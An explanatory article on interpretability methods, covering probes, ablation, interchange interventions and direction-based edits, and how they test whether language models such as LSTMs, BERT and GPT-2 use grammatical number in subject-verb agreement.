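# Editing distributed representations to test what a neural network uses

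## What it means for a network to use a feature, and how an intervention can show it

Representation editing is a method in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher picks a feature of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, changes the network's internal encoding of that feature partway through a computation, and checks whether the output changes to match. This test is useful because a network can encode a feature without using it, and inspecting the network's internal states does not show which features affect the output.

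Much of the work developing this method studies subject-verb agreement in English, because grammar determines the correct verb form in advance. A singular subject takes "is" and a plural subject takes "are". If the network's encoding of the subject as singular or plural determines the verb form, then reversing that encoding should switch the verb form.

### Activations, directions and the agreement test

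A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words. Some models predict the next word of a text, while BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Both kinds turn each word into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list for every position in the sentence. The list for one position at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. It typically holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, one per neuron. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities, so if the subject's grammatical number affects the predicted verb, it must do so through the intermediate activations.

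The agreement test compares the probabilities of two forms of one verb. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) gives an example for BERT, using the sentence "The man with the children waves at us" with the verb hidden. BERT passes if it gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". The plural noun "children" is an agreement attractor. It is closer to the verb than the singular subject "man", so a network that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would fail. Because the two forms differ only in number, comparing them cancels out most other influences on the verb's probability, such as how often men wave at people. Researchers report either how often the correct form is more probable across many sentences or the size of the gap between the two probabilities. Measuring the gap also detects shifts too small to change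 which form is more probable.

Most features involve many neurons, and most neurons respond to several unrelated features. Such an encoding is called a distributed representation. The subject's number is therefore probably spread across many neurons in the activation. The philosophers Millière and Buckner report in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that researchers have largely abandoned the extreme version of the idea that a single neuron holds a feature. Neuroscientists call this version the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only at the thought of one's grandmother.

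A feature that many neurons share can still have a simple geometry. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes an example from Word2Vec, a 2013 technique that gives every word one fixed point in such a space. The step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam", so past tense corresponds to the same direction whichever verb one starts from. That direction need not follow any one neuron's axis. The dot product h·b, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far an activation h extends along a direction b of length 1. A positive value might stand for singular and a negative value for plural. When a feature needs several perpendicular directions, they form a feature subspace.

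The hypothesis that features lie along straight lines does not always hold. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites features that networks encode in the length of an activation, regardless of its direction.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

The usual way to look for a feature is to train a probe. A researcher collects activations, labels each one (say, singular subject or plural subject), trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation, and tests it on activations that it has not seen. Success does establish something. Write Z for the feature and h for the activation. The information that they share is

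I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the feature beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation. As Harding explains, the probe's expected prediction loss cannot fall below H(Z | h). A low enough loss therefore guarantees that the activation carries information about the feature.

Many things carry information whether or not anything uses it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even if no mind or mechanism consults them. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. With the right apparatus, one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

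The problem is acute in neural networks because activations preserve so much of the input. A powerful probe can compute the feature itself from the information about the words that the activations retain. To guard against this, researchers shuffle the labels among word types and retrain the probe. If it still succeeds, it must be memorising. They then prefer probes that fail this control, which are usually simple. But even a simple probe can detect a correlate of the feature instead of the feature. In most sentences, the noun nearest the verb has the same grammatical number as the subject, so a probe can score well on subject number by detecting that noun's number.

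Even if the probe detects exactly what its designer intended, the later layers of the network might still respond only to tense. Grammatical number would have its own direction and the probe would read it without error, but the verb would be the same whatever the number was. Mueller and colleagues warn that probing can return many false positives of this kind, where parts of the activation space correlate with a concept but do not transmit its effect to the output.

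### Observing a value and setting a value

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty in analysing causation. A barometer's reading correlates with storms but does not cause them, because air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to distinguish observing a value from setting it. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but not if someone moved the needle by hand without regard to the air pressure. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | low reading) differs from P(storm), while P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm).

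A probe can find grammatical number in an activation without showing that the network uses it to choose the verb. The sentence determines both the number encoded in the activation and the verb in the output, so the two will correlate even if the network doesn't use the encoded number. To find out whether it does, one has to change the encoded number and see whether the verb changes.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, with everything else held fixed. Here X is the encoded grammatical number and Y is the network's preference between verb forms. Woodward sets four conditions for what counts as an intervention.

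- The intervention alone fixes the value of X. After the edit, the number at that point in the network is whatever the researcher chose, not what the sentence produced.
- The intervention does not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. The encyclopedia's illustration is a placebo effect: patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, although the drug in the pill does nothing. An edit that disturbs tense as well as number has the same flaw.
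- Nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by another route. Running one sentence twice, with and without the edit, helps here, since no difference between inputs can then explain a difference between outputs.
- The other causes of Y keep their values. Whatever else the activation encodes should come through the edit unchanged.

Bypass routes and other causes impose the conditions that are hard to meet in a distributed representation, because the same neurons carry many features. These conditions require an intervention to be selective, but Mueller and colleagues say studies seldom discuss or measure selectivity explicitly.

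### Where to intervene, and what to do there

An experimenter has to decide where in the activation to intervene and what to do there. The intervention might target a neuron or a direction, and it might remove what is there or replace it with another value. Mueller and colleagues treat the choice of unit and the choice of value as distinct topics. Discussions often conflate the two, as though work on neurons always meant removal and work on directions always meant replacement.

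For directions, one formula covers both actions. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the feature subspace. The edited activation is

h′ = h − α Σⱼ (h·bⱼ) bⱼ.

The dot product h·bⱼ measures how far the activation extends along bⱼ, and the formula subtracts α times that extent. Since the directions are perpendicular, the edited activation has the value (1 − α)(h·bⱼ) along each of them. With α = 1 this value is zero, so the edit erases the feature. With α = 2 it is −(h·bⱼ), so the edit reflects the activation, and the feature keeps its strength but changes sign. The edit leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. Researchers find the directions in several ways, for example by training probes or by optimising the effect of swaps between sentences.

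Reflection produces a proper counterfactual edit only if the feature has two values, one on each side of zero. If singular subjects gave values around 5 and plural subjects values around 3, reflecting a singular state would give about −5, which encodes neither singular nor plural.

A network with two neurons shows how the decisions interact. Let the number direction be (1, 1)/√2, where positive values mean singular, and the tense direction be (1, −1)/√2, where positive values mean present. The state (1.5, 0.5) has a number value of (1.5 + 0.5)/√2 = 1.41 and a tense value of (1.5 − 0.5)/√2 = 0.71. Both values are positive, so the state is singular and present, and the network produces the verb "is" if its later layers respond to the signs of the two values.

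Setting the first neuron to zero changes the state to (0, 0.5). Number falls to 0.35 but stays positive, while tense falls to −0.35 and changes sign, so the network produces "was". The verb is still singular, but its tense is wrong. A researcher who recorded only that "is" had become less likely might miss this and conclude that the neuron was important for agreement.

Reflecting along the number direction subtracts 2 × 1.41 × (1, 1)/√2, which is (2, 2), and leaves (−0.5, −1.5). Number is now −1.41, tense is still 0.71, and the verb is "are".

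| Intervention | Edited state | Number | Tense | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.41 | 0.71 | is |
| First neuron set to zero | (0, 0.5) | 0.35 | −0.35 | was |
| First neuron set to its value in the plural state | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.71 | was or were |
| Number direction erased (α = 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.71 | is or are |
| Number direction reflected (α = 2) | (−0.5, −1.5) | −1.41 | 0.71 | are |

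In the third row of the table, the first neuron's value is replaced with its value from the matching plural, present-tense state, instead of being removed. The result is worse than zeroing, because number vanishes and tense reverses completely. The problem is where the edit is made, and no other value would help, because any change to the first neuron moves number and tense by the same amount. Erasing the number direction leaves tense unchanged, even though it only removes information.

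The example favours directions because it puts both features at 45 degrees to the neurons. If number lay along the first neuron's axis, zeroing that neuron and erasing the number direction would be the same operation. The example is also simpler than a real network, which can encode more features than it has neurons. A space with d neurons has only d mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must then overlap, and an edit along one direction will slightly disturb others.

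### The argument for edits over ablation

Millière and Buckner argue that editing a distributed representation in line with a hypothesis tells researchers more than ablation does. Ablation measures how much a neuron contributes to performance. In the 1980s, researchers disabled neurons at random and found that performance declined gradually instead of collapsing, much as it does in injured brains. Later studies disabled chosen neurons to infer their functions from the damage. That inference works well if each neuron has its own function. If features are spread over many neurons, losing one neuron disturbs many features at once, which makes the damage hard to interpret. In artificial networks, researchers can change any activation as they please, so they can alter the encoding in the way that a hypothesis about its meaning prescribes and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Millière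 and Buckner trace this reasoning directly to Woodward's idea of changing one factor as little as possible, holding the rest fixed, and observing the effect on the outcome.

The argument seems right, but it credits one method with two advantages that come from separate changes. Editing directions instead of neurons improves selectivity, and replacing a feature instead of removing it makes the prediction more precise. One of the edits that Millière and Buckner discuss only removes a feature, so it has only the first advantage, like the fourth row of the table.

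One drawback of directions is that they come from a fitting procedure outside the network, whereas neurons are part of the network and researchers can examine them one by one. Mueller and colleagues caution that the procedure may find a direction that the network does not compute with. They also cite work on machine translation that located individual neurons for tense, gender and number and confirmed their roles by changing their values. Experiments on neurons this specialised avoid the problem because they don't require fitting a direction.

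### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, drawing on conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. The activations must carry information about the property (Information), the system must use that information to perform its task (Use), and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property (Misrepresentation). A probe can establish Information, but testing Use and Misrepresentation requires interventions.

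For Use, Harding requires an edit that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving probes for all other properties nearly unchanged. The output should then get worse "in an expected way". To see why the other properties must be preserved, suppose an edit to BERT removes the number of "man" and "children", and "waves" and "wave" become equally likely, as predicted. If the edit has also scrambled the encoding of which words depend on which, without the researcher knowing, the result doesn't show that BERT used number, because the loss of sentence structure could have had the same effect.

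The condition "in an expected way" also matters, as an example that Harding credits to an anonymous referee shows. After "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an edit meant to remove grammatical number brings both to 50%, that supports the claim that the model encodes number. If the edit instead produces 99% "was" and 1% "were", the model has also become worse at the task, but the change has nothing to do with number. Zeroing the first neuron in the two-neuron example produces this second pattern. As a check, Harding adds that the edit should have no effect on inputs where number cannot matter. English past-tense verbs such as "walked" have the same form for singular and plural, so an edit to number that makes "walked" less likely has changed something else.

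To test for Misrepresentation, the researcher starts from a mistake the network makes. Harding imagines BERT rejecting the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing only that encoding, from verb to noun, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of this but rejects Misrepresentation as a criterion. He gives the example of a map of Toronto. A traveller who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that has only the highways right. Success and failure therefore depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. This is a fair objection to making the criterion part of a definition, but the experiment is just as useful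 without it, because a predicted repair is good evidence whether or not representation requires the possibility of error.

Yetman's other complaint, which matters more in practice, is that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a representation should help explain behaviour across all the tasks to which the feature matters. This suggests a further test for agreement. An edit to the subject's number that changes "is" to "are" should also change "itself" to "themselves". If only the verb changes, the edited feature may be narrower than number.

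### Why a specific prediction is the riskier test

Yetman quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao, who says that if one changes a representation, behaviour should change "in *intelligible ways relating to the putative content*". Damage alone does not meet this standard. Many things make a network perform worse, including random noise, the loss of tense and the loss of sentence structure, so if a researcher predicts only a drop in accuracy, the prediction will often come true for a reason other than the one the researcher had in mind.

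Predicting the new answer rules out most of these alternatives. Suppose the network is nearly always correct on a set of sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones. A disturbance unrelated to number might make the network equally likely to produce "is" or "are", or make it produce one form everywhere. Either way, it would pick the grammatical form about half the time. Reversing number should instead produce "are" after singular subjects and "is" after plural ones, so accuracy would fall far below 50%. Indiscriminate damage can't produce that pattern. Because the prediction could easily have failed, its success is stronger evidence for the hypothesis.

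If the network uses the feature, erasing it should leave the network with no preference between the two verb forms, while tense and meaning stay intact. This prediction is more specific than "performance gets worse", but it is closer than the prediction for reversal to what noise might do, so researchers compare erasure with removing random directions. Reversal, however, can push the activation outside its natural distribution and produce the predicted verb by a route the network does not normally take.

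If reversing the encoded number leaves the verb unchanged, the result is harder to interpret. The network may not use the number information at that layer and position. But Harding notes that later layers may instead extract the feature in a way the edit did not touch, or that backup mechanisms further on may cancel the edit's effect. Mueller and colleagues describe how, when researchers intervene on one attention head, a component that carries information between positions, other heads can take over its role. A null result is therefore evidence only against the network using that direction at that layer and position, and the network may still use number elsewhere.

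## Switching off single units in an LSTM

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ablated every neuron of a language model in turn to find out which ones carry the subject's number to the verb. Their network was an LSTM, short for "long short-term memory". Transformers, the family that includes BERT and nearly all current language models, can consult earlier words directly. An LSTM reads one word at a time and cannot look back, so whatever it will need later has to stay in its memory. Each neuron, or unit, keeps one number for this purpose, the cell state C, and updates it at every word t:

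Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(Cₜ)

Here C̃ₜ is a candidate value that the network computes from the current word and its own previous activations. The other three quantities are gates with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the result becomes the unit's activation h, which the rest of the network receives. A unit with f at 1 and i at 0 keeps the same cell state over any number of words. A network could use such a unit to carry the subject's number past an agreement attractor.

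### Two units out of 1,300

The LSTM had two layers of 650 units each. Another group had trained it to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, with no special training on agreement. Lakretz and colleagues tested it on sentences they made by filling templates with random words from short lists. The simplest template puts the verb right after the subject ("the boy greets the guy"). Others insert adverbs or a phrase with a second noun ("the boys near the car greet the guy"). Each combination of singular and plural nouns had 600 sentences.

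They then fixed the activation of each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form the higher probability. If only a few units encoded grammatical number, switching one of them off should lower accuracy sharply. Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, caused the largest drops. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a fall of less than 10%.

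| Between subject and verb | Subject | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | either | 100 | – | – |
| Two joined adverbs | plural | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| Two joined adverbs | singular | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| Singular noun | plural | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Plural noun | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Plural noun | singular | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Singular noun | singular | 99.2 | – | – |

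With unit 776 switched off, the network performed at chance (50%) when a plural subject was followed by a singular attractor, but it still handled singular subjects. Switching off unit 988 produced the opposite pattern. No other unit consistently reduced accuracy to chance when switched off, on sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

This finding depended on the templates. On a mixed set of sentences from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. Averaging accuracy over many sentence types can hide the effect of a unit that matters for only some of them.

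### What the gates and weights added

Lakretz and colleagues examined the gates of both units word by word, because an accuracy drop doesn't show what a unit was doing. At a singular subject, unit 988 clears its old cell state and opens its input gate. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays open until the verb, so the attractor between subject and verb doesn't change the stored value. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. The only exception is that the input gate stays partly open for the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

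The units' outgoing weights fit this account. A unit changes a verb form's score by the unit's activation times its weight to that form. Unit 988 stores "singular" as a negative value, and its weights to singular verb forms are negative, so the product is positive and raises those forms' scores. Its weights to plural forms fall in a separate cluster. Two arbitrary units examined for comparison showed no such separation.

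The gates also need a signal that marks where the subject's phrase ends. To find candidate units, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and looked for units with large weights. One of these, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when another verb comes between them. Its connections to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are unusually positive (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean of all incoming connections), and its connections to their input gates are unusually negative (−16.2 and −7.2). While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes both number units to keep their stored values and block new input. Ablating the whole group of depth-related units hurt agreement across a noun more than ablating random groups of the same size, although in one condition the difference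 was only marginally significant (p = 0.052).

This evidence makes a much stronger case than the ablation alone. General damage to the network might explain why accuracy fell to 50%, but it wouldn't explain why removing unit 776 lowers accuracy only for plural subjects, or why the weights separate singular from plural verbs. Lakretz and colleagues did not test whether setting both units to the values they take for the opposite grammatical number would switch the verb.

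### The short-range code that single ablations missed

No single ablation did much harm when the verb followed the subject directly or after a simple adverb, so the subject's number had to be available somewhere other than units 776 and 988. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict it from all the other units at the moment the network read the subject. They then applied the same probe at later words and scored it by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation of singular from plural, 0.5 for chance and 0 when the probe has every case the wrong way round.

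The probe worked for several words, then fell to an AUC of about 0 at the attractor. The remaining units had switched to encoding the number of the most recent noun. Ten units in the second layer each behaved this way and also had separate weights to singular and plural verbs. Ablating those ten together, with or without units 776 and 988, hurt the easy sentences significantly more than 1,000 random ablations of ten units did.

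The LSTM encoded number both in a few units that keep it across an attractor and in a distributed code that loses it. Ablating one unit at a time revealed only the long-range units. A year earlier, another group had used a probe to adjust the memory of this same LSTM, which can change both encodings. Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb, and they suspect that the short-range units interfered.

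### Twenty Italian networks

One network might have ended up with two number units by accident. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) followed up in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* by studying 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked each network's units by how much ablating each one alone harmed performance, then ablated the top one, the top two and so on up to ten. On sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, every network's accuracy fell to chance after it lost fewer than four units, and average accuracy fell to chance after two. In 19 of the 20 networks, the top-ranked units had the gate pattern seen in English. Gender agreement between a noun and a later adjective depended on similarly few units.

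As the ablations continued, accuracy on the plural-subject sentences fell below chance. A network that has lost the subject's number and defaults to singular verbs would get most of these sentences wrong, so the drop does not show that the ablations reversed the number, as a counterfactual edit should. Reversal would also have to produce plural verbs after singular subjects.

In seven of the networks, the leading unit for grammatical number was bipolar, with a negative value for one number and a positive value for the other. The rest used unipolar units, like those found for English, which are active for only one number.

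The ablations also led to a prediction about ordinary sentences. In "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the network must hold "son" in memory until "avoids" and, within that span, hold "girl" past "fathers" until "loves". Because it has so few long-range units, it should handle the outer verb, "avoids", but fail on the inner verb, "loves". Lakretz and colleagues found that accuracy on such inner verbs fell below chance, whereas Italian speakers found these verbs hard but stayed above chance. The prediction was risky, so its success is good evidence that the ablations had identified the mechanism correctly.

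### Giving a neuron its value for the opposite subject

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021) replaced neurons' values instead of zeroing them. They studied transformers, mainly GPT-2 models with 6 to 48 layers. They extended the LSTM templates to six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each.

They first measured how strongly a model's verb choice depends on the subject. Let y be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, kept the labels "wrong" and "right" as they were, and computed

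total effect = y(changed subject) / y(original subject) − 1.

Suppose a model prefers "approves" by 50 to 1 after "the mother" and "approve" by 50 to 1 after "the mothers". Then y goes from 1/50 to 50, and the total effect is 2,499. In GPT-2, the average total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed its subject. They were higher when adverbs separated the two and lower with an attractor. They were near zero in models with random weights.

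To find the neurons responsible, Finlayson and colleagues kept the original sentence but gave one neuron the value it takes on the sentence with the changed subject. This is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's activation on one input, the base, with its value on another, the source. The neuron's indirect effect is the resulting change in y, again relative to y's original value. An indirect effect of 1 means that changing this one neuron doubled the odds of the wrong verb.

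For each layer, Finlayson and colleagues averaged the largest 5% of neuron effects. When the verb immediately followed its subject, the effects kept growing towards the last layers. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom of the network and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, another model that reads left to right, showed these two profiles, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as two mechanisms, one for adjacent verbs and one for separated verbs. They compare these to the LSTM's short-range and long-range units. XLNet, which learns from many reorderings of each sentence, showed only the second kind of profile.

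The evidence for separate mechanisms is only suggestive, because a layer profile shows where neurons matter but not what they compute. In XLNet, the layer profile conflicts with the neuron overlap. A single mechanism should use the same neurons for every structure, but the overlap was fairly low. The edit also replaces everything in a neuron that varies with the subject, so it could disturb tense, as in the two-neuron example. A ratio between two present-tense forms would not show this.

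### When several features share a neuron

Ablation worked well in the LSTM because a handful of units did one specific job. It works less well in larger models. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested seven language models on 67 English constructions. For each construction, they zeroed the 1% of units whose activity best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they zeroed random units. The average drop across models ranged from 20.91% in Gemma to 0.76% in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent.

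Many of these units served several constructions. Subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books") and reflexive agreement ("himself", "themselves") shared more units with one another than with unrelated constructions. One unit in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52 of the 67 constructions. If zeroing that unit harms agreement, we learn little about agreement in particular.

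Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this problem on six tasks, including arithmetic and science questions but not agreement. They located the components each task needed, then compared the damage from ablating a task's own components with the damage from ablating another task's. For attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons that alternate with attention), the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they selected the components. Single neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of those that mattered for a typical example. Units 776 and 988 were specific and also consistent across sentences, a combination that Li and Subramani did not find in single neurons or in the larger components.

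### Compensation after an ablation

Even a component with one clear job can seem unimportant if others make up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which disables units at random and might be expected to encourage such compensation.

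In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect with single attention heads. Each head adds directly to the logit of the correct next word, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They found this repair in several model families, but the amount varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Perhaps 30% of it came from a rescaling step in which transformers divide each activation by its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the activation, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger.

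In a well-known task, GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads write the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. They therefore remove the main heads first and rank the others by how much more their removal matters than it did before. This ranking found the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best ranking from the intact model.

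Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that most backups are dormant before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 2 to the correct answer, and a later component always subtracts half of whatever that head adds, so the net contribution is 1. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 1 instead of 2. It looks as if another component has compensated, though no component has switched on.

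To tell the two accounts apart, one experiment moved one or two key neurons in small steps from their normal value towards their value for the opposite answer, in four models judging whether statements were true. A dormant backup's response would stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those opposed the key neurons even in the intact model. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that could respond also did so linearly, and all seven were opposing heads. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives this some support, because it describes layers correcting earlier ones on nearly all tokens without any ablation.

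The disagreement affects how to interpret a small ablation effect. If a dormant backup has taken over, the effect understates how much the intact model relied on the ablated component. If another component was always counteracting the ablated one and has now stopped, the effect fairly measures the ablated component's net contribution. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false answers at one position, so we don't know how far their account extends to subject-verb agreement. Both kinds of compensation had less opportunity to occur in the LSTM, because units 776 and 988 are in its last layer and feed the output directly.

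### Which value to put in

Ablating a component means replacing its value, most simply with zero. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on a randomly chosen input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zeroing removes both a component's average and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The average can matter a great deal because later layers were trained with it present.

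Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts a value that gives later layers wrong information or conflicts with the rest of the activation in a way that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least harm. On the task with Mary and John, replacing the median component with this constant did 11.1% as much harm as zeroing it, 33.0% as much as using its mean and 17.7% as much as resampling it. Since their constant also carries no information about the input, they attribute all of the excess harm to spoofing, which would therefore account for most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation.

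Ahmad and colleagues place all these choices on one scale. Take a component with value a on the input, a′ on the matching input with the opposite feature value, and midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. Setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and −1 swaps it for its opposite. Applying the formula to invented values for number units like those in the LSTMs shows that setting a unit to zero can have different effects.

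| Value for singular / plural | Zeroing on a singular sentence | Zeroing on a plural sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / −0.8 (bipolar) | λ = 0: number removed | λ = 0: number removed |
| 0 / −0.8 (unipolar, plural) | λ = 1: no change | λ = −1: full swap |
| 5 / 3 | λ = −4: far past plural | λ = 4: plural exaggerated |

Unit 776 resembles the neuron in the second row, which would explain why zeroing it affected only plural subjects. Its value after a singular subject was already close to zero. With a plural subject, the model's choice of verb form fell to chance instead of switching to the singular, presumably because unit 988 was also inactive, so neither unit encoded a number. Zero was therefore a reasonable replacement value in the LSTM, where activations lie between −1 and 1, but it can be a poor one for a neuron like the one in the third row.

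The choice of replacement value doesn't always change the conclusion. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their experiments with mean ablation and got the same main results, as did Li and Subramani. Rankings of methods are more sensitive to this choice. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for locating important components on tasks that include grammatical agreement, and several methods that do well under interchange interventions do much worse under zero ablation.

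*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced much of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a transformer with a billion parameters, to 18 neurons and one attention head, selected partly by hand. The intact model favoured the correct verb by 3.48 in log-probability, or odds of about 32 to 1. Removing the components by setting them to their mean values cut this to 0.76, about 2 to 1. Replacing their values with those from the sentence with the opposite subject took it to −2.29, about 10 to 1 for the other verb. Only the replacement reversed the preference, which general damage to the model would rarely do.

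This circuit formed only after long training. After 2,000 of its 143,000 steps, the model was already 99.0% accurate, but control of the verb was spread over many more neurons. Yao and colleagues found that even in the final circuit, grammatical number travels from subject to verb along one direction in the attention head's 256-dimensional output, rather than in a neuron of its own. That direction accounted for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement, and swapping the other 255 dimensions barely changed the verb.

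## Adjusting an LSTM's memory with a number classifier

In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues edited the same LSTM's encoding of grammatical number across all of its units together, a year before Lakretz and colleagues switched off the units one at a time. They trained a linear classifier to read number from the network's memory and used it to calculate how that memory should change. They made the change just after the subject and let the network continue to the verb, where it chose the right form more often.

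### Where the errors begin

Giulianelli and colleagues used probes, which they call diagnostic classifiers, to predict whether the main verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. Each of the LSTM's two layers had five classifiers, one each for the activation, the cell state and the three gates. They trained the classifiers on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, and tested them separately on sentences where the network had chosen the right verb and sentences where it had chosen the wrong one. The classifier for the second layer's cell state was the most accurate. Averaged over the words of a sentence, it was 91% accurate when the network chose correctly and 65% when it did not.

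To find when the two groups diverge, they trained a new classifier for each position in the sentence and tested it at every other position. The subject was at position 0, an attractor at 3 and the verb at 6. When the network chose correctly, the classifiers for positions 1 to 5 worked on one another's data, but those for the subject and the verb transferred poorly. The network therefore seems to encode number one way at the subject and in another, more stable way over the words that follow.

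When the network later chose the wrong verb, the classifier's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues infer that many errors begin with a poor encoding of the subject.

The two long-range units, by contrast, nearly always held the right number, even when the network then got the verb wrong. A classifier reads all 650 units of a layer, so the many units that track the latest noun's number may have outweighed those two. The sentences also differed, with subjects harder to identify in those from Wikipedia than in the short templates.

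### One step down the gradient

If errors begin at the subject, an edit there should prevent some of them. Giulianelli and colleagues used four classifiers for this, one for the activation and one for the cell state of each layer. The network reads up to the subject and stops. The classifier then computes the probability that the verb is singular,

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w contains one weight per unit, b is a constant and σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The correct label y is 1 for singular and 0 for plural. The classifier's error is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The gradient of this error with respect to h is (p − y)w, and it points the way in which the error grows fastest. *Recoding latent sentence representations* (2021), a thesis that generalises the method, describes the edit as a step in the opposite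 direction:

h′ = h − η(p − y)w.

The step size η was 0.5. The edit moves the activation along the classifier's direction w, and moves it farther the more wrong the classifier is. Suppose w has a squared length of 4 and the correct label is singular. A score of −1 (p = 0.27) rises to 0.46 (p = 0.61), which changes the prediction to singular. A score of 3 rises only to 3.09, because the prediction was already correct. A score of −3 rises to −1.09, so the classifier still predicts plural, but less confidently. Unlike a reflection, this edit may leave the encoded value unchanged.

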